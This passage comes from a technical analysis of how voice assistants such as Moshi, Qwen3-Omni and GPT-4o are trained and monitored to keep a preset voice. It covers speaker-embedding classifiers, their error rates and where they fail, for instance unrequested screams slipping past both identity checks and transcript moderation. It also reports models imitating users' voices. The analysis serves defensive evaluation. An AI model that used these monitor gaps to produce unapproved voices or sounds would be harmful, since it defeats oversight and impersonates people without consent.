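Défossez and colleagues at Kyutai measured something similar with memorised recordings. They played the pre-trained Moshi model the first three seconds of the most frequently repeated clip in its training data, and at a temperature of 0.8 it reproduced the rest 98.4 percent of the time. After fine-tuning for conversation, the model did not reproduce the clip in any of 1,000 attempts, but the researchers warned that someone could override the fine-tuning. Removing duplicated clips from the training data also brought the rate to zero, without any fine-tuning. Removing recordings would not work for the ability to speak in other voices, because the recordings that teach a model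 many voices also teach it to speak.

Chen found that 2.5 minutes of speech per person is enough to give Qwen3-Omni's Talker a new voice. The Talker could hardly learn a voice from so little speech if post-training had erased its general ability to produce other voices.

A second result from Chen gives weaker support for the same conclusion. With the preset set to Ethan, the released Talker predicted recordings of 64 other people with an average score of 58.2 nats per frame, where lower is better. Random guessing among 2,048 entries for each of the 16 tokens would score 122. So the Talker could predict other people's speech quite well with the Ethan preset, given their words and the preceding frames of each recording. Some of that ability would apply to any voice, and there is no score for Ethan's own speech for comparison.

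### One actor and many users

Moshi has no voice sample in its context, so everything depends on its training. Kyutai fixed the assistant's voice only in the last of four stages. The hours below are the number of training steps multiplied by the audio in each step, leaving out batches of pure text, so they count repeated recordings more than once:

| Stage | Voice in the assistant's position | Audio processed |
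|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | All speakers, mixed into one stream | About 8 million hours |
| Post-training | One speaker picked at random from each recording | About 720,000 hours |
| Fine-tuning on phone calls | One of the two callers, picked at random | About 6,700 hours |
| Instruction training | The actor's voice, synthesised | About 81,000 hours |

Only about 1 percent of the training audio taught Moshi to speak in a single voice. In the middle two stages, the assistant's stream could contain almost anyone's voice, and the model learned to continue that voice.

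For the last stage of training, Défossez and colleagues generated more than 20,000 hours of conversation with a speech synthesiser. They used the actor's voice for Moshi throughout and picked a random voice for the user in each example. Because the user's voice doesn't help predict how Moshi should sound, the model does best by ignoring it.

Some of these conversations contain requests such as to sound angry or to talk like a pirate. The synthesiser still used the actor's voice, so Moshi learned to change its delivery on request without changing the speaker.

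### Noise and echo

Kyutai also deliberately degraded the user's audio in the instruction data. Défossez and colleagues changed the user's volume half of the time, to between about one sixteenth and more than five times the original amplitude. They added background noise 30 percent of the time, at up to twice the amplitude of the speech. They interrupted the noise with stretches of silence so that the model would also train on rooms becoming quiet or loud.

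Training with echo is more directly relevant to voices. When a phone plays the assistant through its loudspeaker, the microphone picks up some of that speech and adds it to the user's stream. A model trained without echo might mistake it for a person who sounds like the assistant. Défossez and colleagues simulated echo by adding a copy of Moshi's speech to the user's track, delayed by 100 to 500 milliseconds and at no more than a fifth of its original amplitude. They applied the echo, along with simulated room reverberation, 30 percent of the time.

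Moshi's own track stayed clean, so the model learned to answer a noisy user in a clear, steady voice. This is sensible preparation for noisy places, which OpenAI linked to some imitations. Kyutai did not compare versions trained with and without the noise, so the noise's effect on the voice is unknown.

### Testing whether Moshi keeps its voice

Défossez and colleagues tested the result on 100 hours of generated conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker. They used a version of WavLM built to recognise speakers to compute a speaker embedding for each segment of Moshi's speech, then checked whether the segment was more similar to Moshi's first segment in the conversation or to the other speaker's. They left out segments that started in the first 15 seconds, because Moshi's opening turn served as the reference.

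Moshi's speech was closer to its own reference in 10,249 segments (98.7 percent) and closer to the other speaker's in 133 (1.3 percent). Défossez and colleagues conclude that a consistent voice in the instruction data is enough to "almost surely" keep Moshi from using another voice, with no further control while it speaks.

That claim is too strong for a rate of 1.3 percent. If all 133 segments were real imitations and occurred independently, about 23 percent of conversations with 20 such segments would contain at least one. Most of the 133 may well be measurement errors, since embedding networks can be unreliable on short or noisy segments. The team could have estimated the error rate by running the same test on recordings of two people talking, or by listening to the 133 segments, but it reports neither.

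The test can also miss changes of voice. A segment that scores 0.5 against Moshi's reference and 0.4 against the other speaker passes, although 0.5 might mean the voice has drifted far. The reference is Moshi's own first segment, so a conversation that began in the wrong voice and stayed there would also pass.

To look for drift, Défossez and colleagues grouped the segments by starting time:

| Start of the segment | Segments | Closer to Moshi's reference |
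|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 seconds | 2,034 | 98.4% |
| 25 to 30 seconds | 2,006 | 99.2% |
| 30 to 35 seconds | 1,998 | 99.1% |
| 35 to 40 seconds | 2,019 | 99.2% |
| 40 to 45 seconds | 1,994 | 99.3% |

The voice is stable over these 25 seconds, but the model's context holds four minutes, so this is a short test for drift.

The groups also don't add up to the total. They contain 10,051 segments and, after rounding, about 97 of the mismatches. If the total covers the same conversations, the other 331 segments contain about 36 mismatches, a rate of roughly 11 percent. Those segments must have started before 20 seconds or after 45, but Kyutai's published figures don't show which. Late mismatches could be the first sign of drift, while early ones might come from the overlap of the opening turns.

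### Preset speakers after retraining

The unmodified Qwen3-Omni kept its preset voice in Chen's small test. But it takes turns in conversation, and other teams have retrained it to listen while it speaks. This retraining could disturb the preset voices, as Chen's drift experiments showed. One way to limit the risk is to freeze the Talker, leaving its weights unchanged.

*D2* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at MIT and IBM, describes a conversion of this kind. Chen cites it as a system with a frozen Talker, but the paper's training details contradict this. The team froze some parts of the Talker and the decoder that produces the final sound. It adapted the Talker's attention layers and several other parts with LoRA, which trains small matrices added alongside the original weights, and fully retrained the layers that read and predict audio tokens.

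Freezing only part of the Talker offers limited protection, because Chen also used LoRA, and it was enough to replace two preset voices. Even a completely frozen Talker would receive different inputs if the Thinker changed.

The training data for D2 resembles Kyutai's. Chang and colleagues had a speech synthesiser read all the model's replies in one fixed voice and gave each simulated user one of 904 other voices. The converted model also receives its own recent speech as input, encoded in the same way as the user's, and learned markers distinguish the two. Moshi distinguishes them by position.

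D2 does less well when the user pauses. In a test where the user paused briefly mid-sentence, the converted Qwen3-Omni wrongly began to speak in 78.7 percent of cases when it updated every 80 milliseconds, and in 38.4 percent when it updated about once a second. Moshi did so in every case. An assistant that often interrupts the user will encounter many unfinished turns, which may encourage turn confusion. Chang and colleagues did not check whether the voice got worse.

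Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexOmni*, retrained the Talker more openly. They trained the Thinker and the Talker alternately, freezing one while training the other, and used a learning rate ten times higher for the Talker. Their model works in 480-millisecond slices. At each slice, the Talker receives the audio tokens of all its earlier speech, which should help each slice match the last but also lets an error carry over into later slices.

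Neither team's main results include a test of whether the voice stays the same. Huang and colleagues measured turn-taking, audio understanding, general ability, speech recognition and delay. Chang and colleagues did score the sound, using UTMOS, an automatic estimate of how listeners would rate speech quality. The converted Qwen3-Omni scored 4.54 against 4.46 for the original, and a conversion of a second model, LLaMA-Omni 2, scored 4.16 against 4.43. Both versions of Qwen3-Omni used the preset voice Chelsie, although the converted one was trained on replies in another synthesiser's voice. Because UTMOS doesn't measure who is speaking, the converted model's Chelsie could have come to sound like a different person without lowering the score.

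### Voices that customers supply

For a preset voice, the developer needs one agreement, with the actor. Consent is harder to establish when customers can add voices by cloning a sample, as they can with Qwen3.5-Omni.

Chen has released the tools for adding voices to Qwen3-Omni and asks people to adapt the model to another person's voice only with that person's consent. Nobody can enforce this request once others have downloaded the tools. The sample voices come from two public speech collections, and Chen's release follows their licences. These licences permit reuse of the recordings, but the speakers may not have expected to become the voice of an assistant.

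A company that runs the model on its own servers can check more. For example, it could ask the owner of the voice to read out a new sentence, then measure the recording's speaker similarity to the uploaded sample. This would stop someone who has only an old recording of a colleague, unless they used a cloning tool to synthesise the new sentence. To prevent that, the check would also have to detect synthetic speech or take place in person.

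None of these checks covers the caller's consent. Chang and colleagues recommend informed consent from users, because models that listen while they speak process incoming audio continuously.

### One voice or any voice

Kyutai's approach gives the developer the most control over the voice but is less flexible. Moshi comes in male and female versions, Moshiko and Moshika, which are separately fine-tuned models according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models. A third voice would presumably need another round of synthetic conversations and fine-tuning. OpenAI's approach is more flexible because a model that follows a voice sample can in principle take on a new voice without retraining, but the developer has to rely on the model never mistaking the user's speech for the sample.

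The conflict is stronger in translation. In a meeting between three French speakers and an English colleague, a translator with one preset voice makes all three sound like the same person. A translator that keeps each speaker's timbre lets the colleague hear who is talking. But training examples for this kind of translation reward the model for speaking in the user's voice, which the assistant's examples teach it to avoid.

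A model trained both to translate in the user's voice and to converse in a preset voice has to use the context to determine which voice to produce. If a user asks it to translate a sentence and then asks about the weather, the translation should come in the user's voice and the forecast in the preset one. A developer could avoid this problem by training separate models for translation and conversation, much as Kyutai trained a separate model for each of its two voices, but would then have to maintain both and switch between them during a call.

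## Checking the voice while the model speaks

Even after post-training on approved voices, GPT-4o has a small chance of speaking in the wrong voice, so OpenAI also runs a classifier on its speech. The classifier checks the audio as the model generates it and blocks the output if the voice isn't the chosen preset. OpenAI has not published the classifier's design, but there is a standard way to build such a check, and its tradeoffs probably apply to OpenAI's version too.

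### A streaming check, step by step

Before any conversation takes place, the developer computes speaker embeddings for several recordings of the preset voice and averages them into one reference. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026), a paper on authorised uses of voice cloning, uses this recipe to test whether a clip belongs to a particular person. While the model speaks, the software then repeats four steps:

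1. Take the last few seconds of generated audio, called a window.
2. Compute the window's speaker embedding.
3. Calculate the cosine between that embedding and the reference.
4. Stop the audio if the result is below a threshold. Otherwise, move the window forward and start again.

Take the toy voices used earlier, with the preset at (3, 4, 0) and the user at (0, 3, 4). Suppose the model switches from the preset voice to the user's ten seconds into a reply. The window is three seconds long and moves forward one second at a time. If a window containing both voices had an embedding between the two, in proportion to the time each voice takes up, the scores would be:

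| Window | Seconds in the user's voice | Similarity to the preset |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 seconds | 0 | 1.00 |
| 8 to 11 seconds | 1 | 0.94 |
| 9 to 12 seconds | 2 | 0.75 |
| 10 to 13 seconds | 3 | 0.48 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the check stops the reply two seconds after the switch. A threshold of 0.95 would stop it after one second, but would also stop many normal replies, because real speech in the preset voice never scores a steady 1.00.

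The right threshold depends on the embedding network. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) cut the speech of four models into three-second pieces and compared each piece with the first minute of the same conversation. MiniCPM-o 4.5 kept a fairly stable voice, yet the average similarity was only about 0.77. With that network, a threshold of 0.8 would interrupt a model that was behaving well.

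*Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish text-to-speech service that checks whether customers who want to clone a voice own that voice. A customer reads a random sentence aloud, and the software compares the reading with the uploaded recordings, using a threshold of 0.45 to decide whether they match. In a test with 13 speakers, this threshold accepted 11 of 2,460 impostor pairs of recordings, or 0.45 percent. It reportedly rejected 0.5 percent of genuine readings, but that is less than one of the test's 84 genuine pairs, so the figure must be an estimate of some kind rather than a count.

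### Short windows make more mistakes

A shorter window would catch a change of voice sooner, but it contains less evidence about who is speaking. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system rejects genuine matches as often as it accepts false ones. *Recursive Attentive Pooling for Extracting Speaker Embeddings from Multi-Speaker Recordings* (2024) gives this rate for pairs of recordings cut to different lengths:

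| Length of each recording | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 16.41% |
| 2 seconds | 5.18% |
| 3 seconds | 2.67% |
| 5 seconds | 1.39% |
| 10 seconds | 1.20% |

Most of the improvement comes in the first three seconds, and going from five seconds to ten hardly helps.

Checking a preset voice is easier than this table suggests, because only the window has to be short and the developer can make the reference as long as it likes. In *DAME* (2026), a standard network had an equal error rate of 1.02 percent on full recordings and 4.33 percent when it compared a one-second clip with a five-second reference. Training designed for short clips reduced the second figure to 3.29 percent. But results at one second vary a lot between systems. In *Beyond Short Segments* (2026), the ordinary network's error rate rose from 2.393 percent at three seconds to 18.437 percent at one second, where the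 improved version had 8.334 percent.

Even an error rate of 4.33 percent would be far too high for a live conversation, because the check runs repeatedly. If the assistant speaks for five minutes in total and the software tests each second once, the 300 tests would produce about 13 false alarms. The developer could lower the threshold, but the software would then miss more real changes. Alternatively, the software could stop the reply only after three failed tests in a row. If errors were independent, it would stop a reply by mistake in about 2.4 percent of conversations. But errors in neighbouring seconds are unlikely to be independent, since a whispered sentence could fail several tests in succession. Waiting for three failures also takes three seconds, which brings back the delay.

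### Checking before the user hears anything

A system that generates speech faster than it plays can check the audio before sending it. *Alania-2* works up to two chunks ahead of playback, with at most 140 characters of text in each chunk. It rejects a chunk that is empty, runs too long, contains a pause of more than a second or has no voiced speech. For the built-in voices, it also rejects a chunk whose median pitch is outside the voice's range. The service then regenerates the chunk up to twice and keeps the best attempt.

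Regenerating a chunk disrupts the user much less than ending the call. But the service always sends something, so if all three attempts are bad, the user hears the least bad one. The service also sends the first chunk in 0.16-second steps as the model produces it, before these checks can run. Pitch is a weak test of identity because many people share a pitch range.

A text-to-speech service can generate audio ahead of playback because it already has the text. Moshi can't, because each 80-millisecond step depends on what the user is doing at that moment. GPT-4o answers after the user has finished, so it could in principle generate a few seconds ahead. OpenAI does not say whether it holds back any audio for the classifier. If it doesn't, a user may hear the start of an imitation before the classifier cuts it off. If the model generates audio at normal speaking speed, holding back three seconds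 would remove most of its speed advantage over a cascaded system, because GPT-4o otherwise answers in about a third of a second.

### OpenAI's results

The classifier is described as detecting voices that aren't on OpenAI's approved list, but also as blocking output that doesn't match the chosen preset. These rules conflict when the model switches from one preset to another, because the new voice is on the list but isn't the one the user chose. OpenAI seems to apply the stricter rule, since the test samples that the classifier was supposed to catch included other preset voices.

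OpenAI reports that its system catches "100% of meaningful deviations" from the preset voice on internal tests. The samples were of three kinds: speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt in its reply, and assorted recordings of people. It also gives results over whole conversations, with a note that the non-English figures are a sample across roughly the 20 most widely spoken languages:

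| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Non-English | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Recall is the share of real deviations that the classifier caught. Precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. In English, about 4 alarms in 100 were false.

The 100 percent figure depends on what counts as a "meaningful" deviation, which OpenAI doesn't define. If the preset voice became a little deeper and rougher over a minute, the classifier could miss the change and still score 100 percent, as long as OpenAI didn't count it as meaningful. The result would be much more informative if the definition were based on what listeners notice. If it were based on the classifier's own similarity score, perfect recall would be almost automatic.

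The mix of samples matters too. Another preset voice or a recording of a stranger is probably easy to catch because the whole clip is in the wrong voice. A reply that changes voice mid-sentence is harder to catch, and that is the failure testers encountered. OpenAI doesn't say how many samples of each kind it used. If 20 were real imitations and the classifier caught all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

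The classifier may also be less precise in some languages than the non-English figure suggests. If each of 20 languages had the same number of alarms, a precision of 0.96 in 19 of them and 0.76 in the other would average 0.95. OpenAI says red teaming data showed that the classifier's performance differed between languages, but it doesn't give the results.

OpenAI acknowledges that conversations in languages other than English may end unnecessarily, and calls this "a product quality and usability issue". It doesn't say why this happens, but one possibility is that a preset voice sounds somewhat different in Hindi than in English, so a reference made from English recordings fits it less well.

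### How many normal conversations would it cut off?

Precision depends on how common real deviations are in the test, so it can't be carried over to everyday use. OpenAI has published neither the makeup of its test set nor the rate of deviations among users, so the figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose the voice deviates in 1 in 10,000 real conversations.

With perfect recall, the share of normal conversations that trigger a false alarm is

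$$f = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-P}{P}$$

where $P$ is the precision and $\pi$ is the share of test conversations with a deviation. At a precision of 0.96, the second factor is 0.04 / 0.96, or about 0.042. If half the test set were deviations, the first factor would be 1, and the classifier would flag 4.2 percent of normal conversations. If deviations made up 1 percent of the test set, it would flag only 0.042 percent.

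In real use, there would be 9,999 normal conversations for each one with a deviation:

| | Test set half deviations | Test set 1% deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conversations flagged | 4.2% | 0.042% |
| False alarms per real deviation | About 417 | About 4 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.24% | 19% |
| False alarms in a million conversations | About 41,700 | About 420 |

Both columns are consistent with the published precision of 0.96. In the first, the classifier would be a serious nuisance, wrongly ending roughly one normal conversation in 24, while in the second hardly anyone would notice it. A precision of 0.95, as in the other languages, gives about a quarter more false alarms in either case.

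Balanced test sets are common in machine learning, but OpenAI probably would not have launched a product that dropped one call in 24, so the second column may be closer to the truth. OpenAI's existing figures do not show how often the classifier cuts people off. The company could settle this by publishing the false alarm rate on ordinary conversations, which doesn't depend on how many deviations the test contains.

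### Sounds that pass an identity check

An identity check should let through a scream in the correct preset voice, because the speaker is the right one. In practice, the scream might trigger a false alarm, since embedding networks learn mostly from ordinary speech. The check would then have caught the scream only by accident, and it would be less likely to flag a sob or an angry sentence.

OpenAI also moderates the words. It transcribes the user's and the model's audio, runs its existing text moderation model on the transcripts, and blocks the reply if it finds potentially harmful language. The separate check for erotic or violent requests, described earlier, also relies on a transcript. Neither check works well on wordless sounds, because a speech recogniser will usually leave a moan or a gunshot out of the transcript or turn it into a meaningless word.

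An unrequested scream can therefore get past both the identity check and moderation, as can the angry "ten past four" from the earlier bus example.

In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) propose checking the sound and the words in parallel. One part of their system estimates from the waveform whether a clip contains, for example, gunfire, a distress scream, sexual sounds or a child's voice. The other transcribes the speech and classifies the text. Rules then combine the two results, so a developer can block sexual words in a child's voice while allowing a child's voice on its own.

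On clips without speech, Kang and colleagues' system was right 87.6 percent of the time. Gemini 3 scored 74.9 percent and OpenAI's GPT-Audio 72.0 percent when the researchers prompted them to act as safety judges. Kang and colleagues also built the test, which gives their system an advantage. They report 81.5 percent for the waveform part alone on these clips, but under their scoring rule only that part counts there, so this figure should match the 87.6 percent.

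The waveform part starts from a ready-made speaker-embedding network, which Kang and colleagues left unchanged by default while they trained a small classifier on top. Developers who already run an identity check could presumably use the same network to compare voices and detect screams. The software would still need the conversation to tell whether anyone wanted the scream.

Audio may help less in routine moderation. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026) compares transcripts with audio on data in over 100 languages from a video and live-streaming platform. Replacing the transcript with audio raised a combined score for precision and recall (from 0 to 1) by 0.041 on one set of about 45,500 samples. On a second set of about 117,400, the gain was only 0.003 until the researchers adapted the audio model to the task. Unlike an assistant's unprompted scream, harmful content on such a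 platform is often in the words, which a transcript can capture.

### Music filters and the ban on singing

OpenAI describes a dedicated filter for only one kind of nonverbal sound, music. It also updated some of its text filters to work on spoken conversations and, in the limited alpha of Advanced Voice Mode in 2024, instructed the model not to sing.

These copyright measures could also stop some music that nobody requested. A text filter can detect the lyrics of a famous song even if the model merely recites them, but only an audio filter would catch a hummed tune. The instruction not to sing only makes singing less likely, whereas a filter can block the sound after the model generates it.

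OpenAI gives no precision or recall for the music filters. A half-second, advertisement-like jingle would be hard for any of them to detect because it is short and overlaps with speech. A filter sensitive enough to catch it might also block an assistant with a lively, sing-song way of talking.

### Detecting gradual drift

A voice can also change too slowly for any single window to look wrong. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports that speaker similarity for one model's speech decoder fell from 0.757 to 0.685 over four consecutive turns with voices that were not in its training data. Intelligibility and estimated sound quality barely changed, so a developer who monitored only those would have missed the drift. The researchers link it mainly to unfamiliar voices, which suggests that a preset voice included in training should drift less.

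*A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a detector that needs no reference recording. The detector divides a clip into three segments, computes an embedding for each, and calculates the similarity between each adjacent pair. It then puts the two similarity scores into a written prompt that asks a language model whether the speaker changed. The abstract describes the segments as overlapping, but the method section describes them as coming one after another.

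The benchmark contains 128 human-checked clips of synthetic speech, each 9 to 40 seconds long. Half have drift, either a sudden change of speaker or a cross-fade from one voice to another. The other half keep one speaker, but in 32 of those clips the researchers altered the speed or pitch or added background noise to make them harder to classify.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 100 percent. GPT-4o scored 90.7 percent when given the similarity scores. A fixed rule that reported drift whenever either similarity fell below 0.90 scored about 62 percent. A single threshold works poorly because some clips without drift had similarities as low as 0.77, while some with drift stayed at 0.80 or above.

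The fixed rule is a very weak baseline. Half of the clips have drift, so labeling every clip as drift would give a precision of 50 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 score of 66.7 percent, which is higher than the rule's. The language model also received only two numbers per clip, so a better rule using those numbers could in principle do just as well. Huang and colleagues list a threshold of 0.96 beside GPT-4o's best result, and some of GPT-4o's advantage may come from a better threshold.

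The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee. If same-speaker similarities average at least $\mu_0$, different-speaker similarities average at most $\mu'$, and the threshold $\tau$ lies between them, then the probability of a wrong answer is at most

$$4\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \Delta = \min(\mu_0 - \tau,\ \tau - \mu')$$

where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the scores. When the threshold is two spreads away from each average, the bound is 0.54, which is worse than tossing a coin. At three spreads it is 0.044. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range of the scores and not their spread, so the bound holds only if extreme scores are as rare as in a bell curve. With the overlap in the benchmark, the guarantee offers little reassurance.

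Comparing neighbouring segments can also miss gradual drift in long conversations. If each segment's embedding turns a further 15 degrees in the same direction, neighbours always score 0.97, but the seventh segment is 90 degrees from the first and scores 0 against it. Comparing each segment with the preset voice would easily catch this. Neighbour comparison therefore suits recordings without a reference voice, and a developer with its own preset voice needs it less. The benchmark also contains no live dialogue.

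Leaving voice measurement to an embedding network seems sensible, though these networks also make mistakes. Ayllon and colleagues tested whether systems could tell if two clips came from the same speaker. The best general model that takes audio directly was right 69.0 percent of the time, compared with 89.5 percent for TitaNet Large, the best dedicated speaker-verification network, and 88.0 percent for another, ECAPA-TDNN.

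Live conversations bring problems that don't appear in a benchmark of short clips. Kim and colleagues simulated 90 ten-minute conversations with each of four models. The voices of Moshi, PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat became less consistent over time, though Raon-SpeechChat's did so mostly in the last two or three minutes. Some models' speech broke down into sounds that weren't words. Further training, combined with compressing the older parts of the conversation, reduced the decline in content and voice by 71 to 96 percent in the three models the team tried it on. As in Kyutai's own test of Moshi, a conversation that began in the wrong voice would count as stable.

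### Newer voice models

OpenAI has since replaced the 2024 voice mode. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a broader system that checks inputs and outputs during the conversation. When the system finds potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in text or end the call. The card gives no precision or recall for a voice check on the new models, and OpenAI doesn't say whether a change of voice counts as unsafe content or whether the 2024 classifier is still running.

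The most relevant result comes from red teaming, in which internal and external testers examined the new models without system-level safeguards. OpenAI found voice cloning and impersonation to be "policy-compliant by default". This is encouraging because it concerns the models themselves, not a filter behind them. But OpenAI does not say how many attempts the testers made. The phrase also seems to describe how the models respond to requests to copy a voice, whereas the imitations of 2024 happened without a request.
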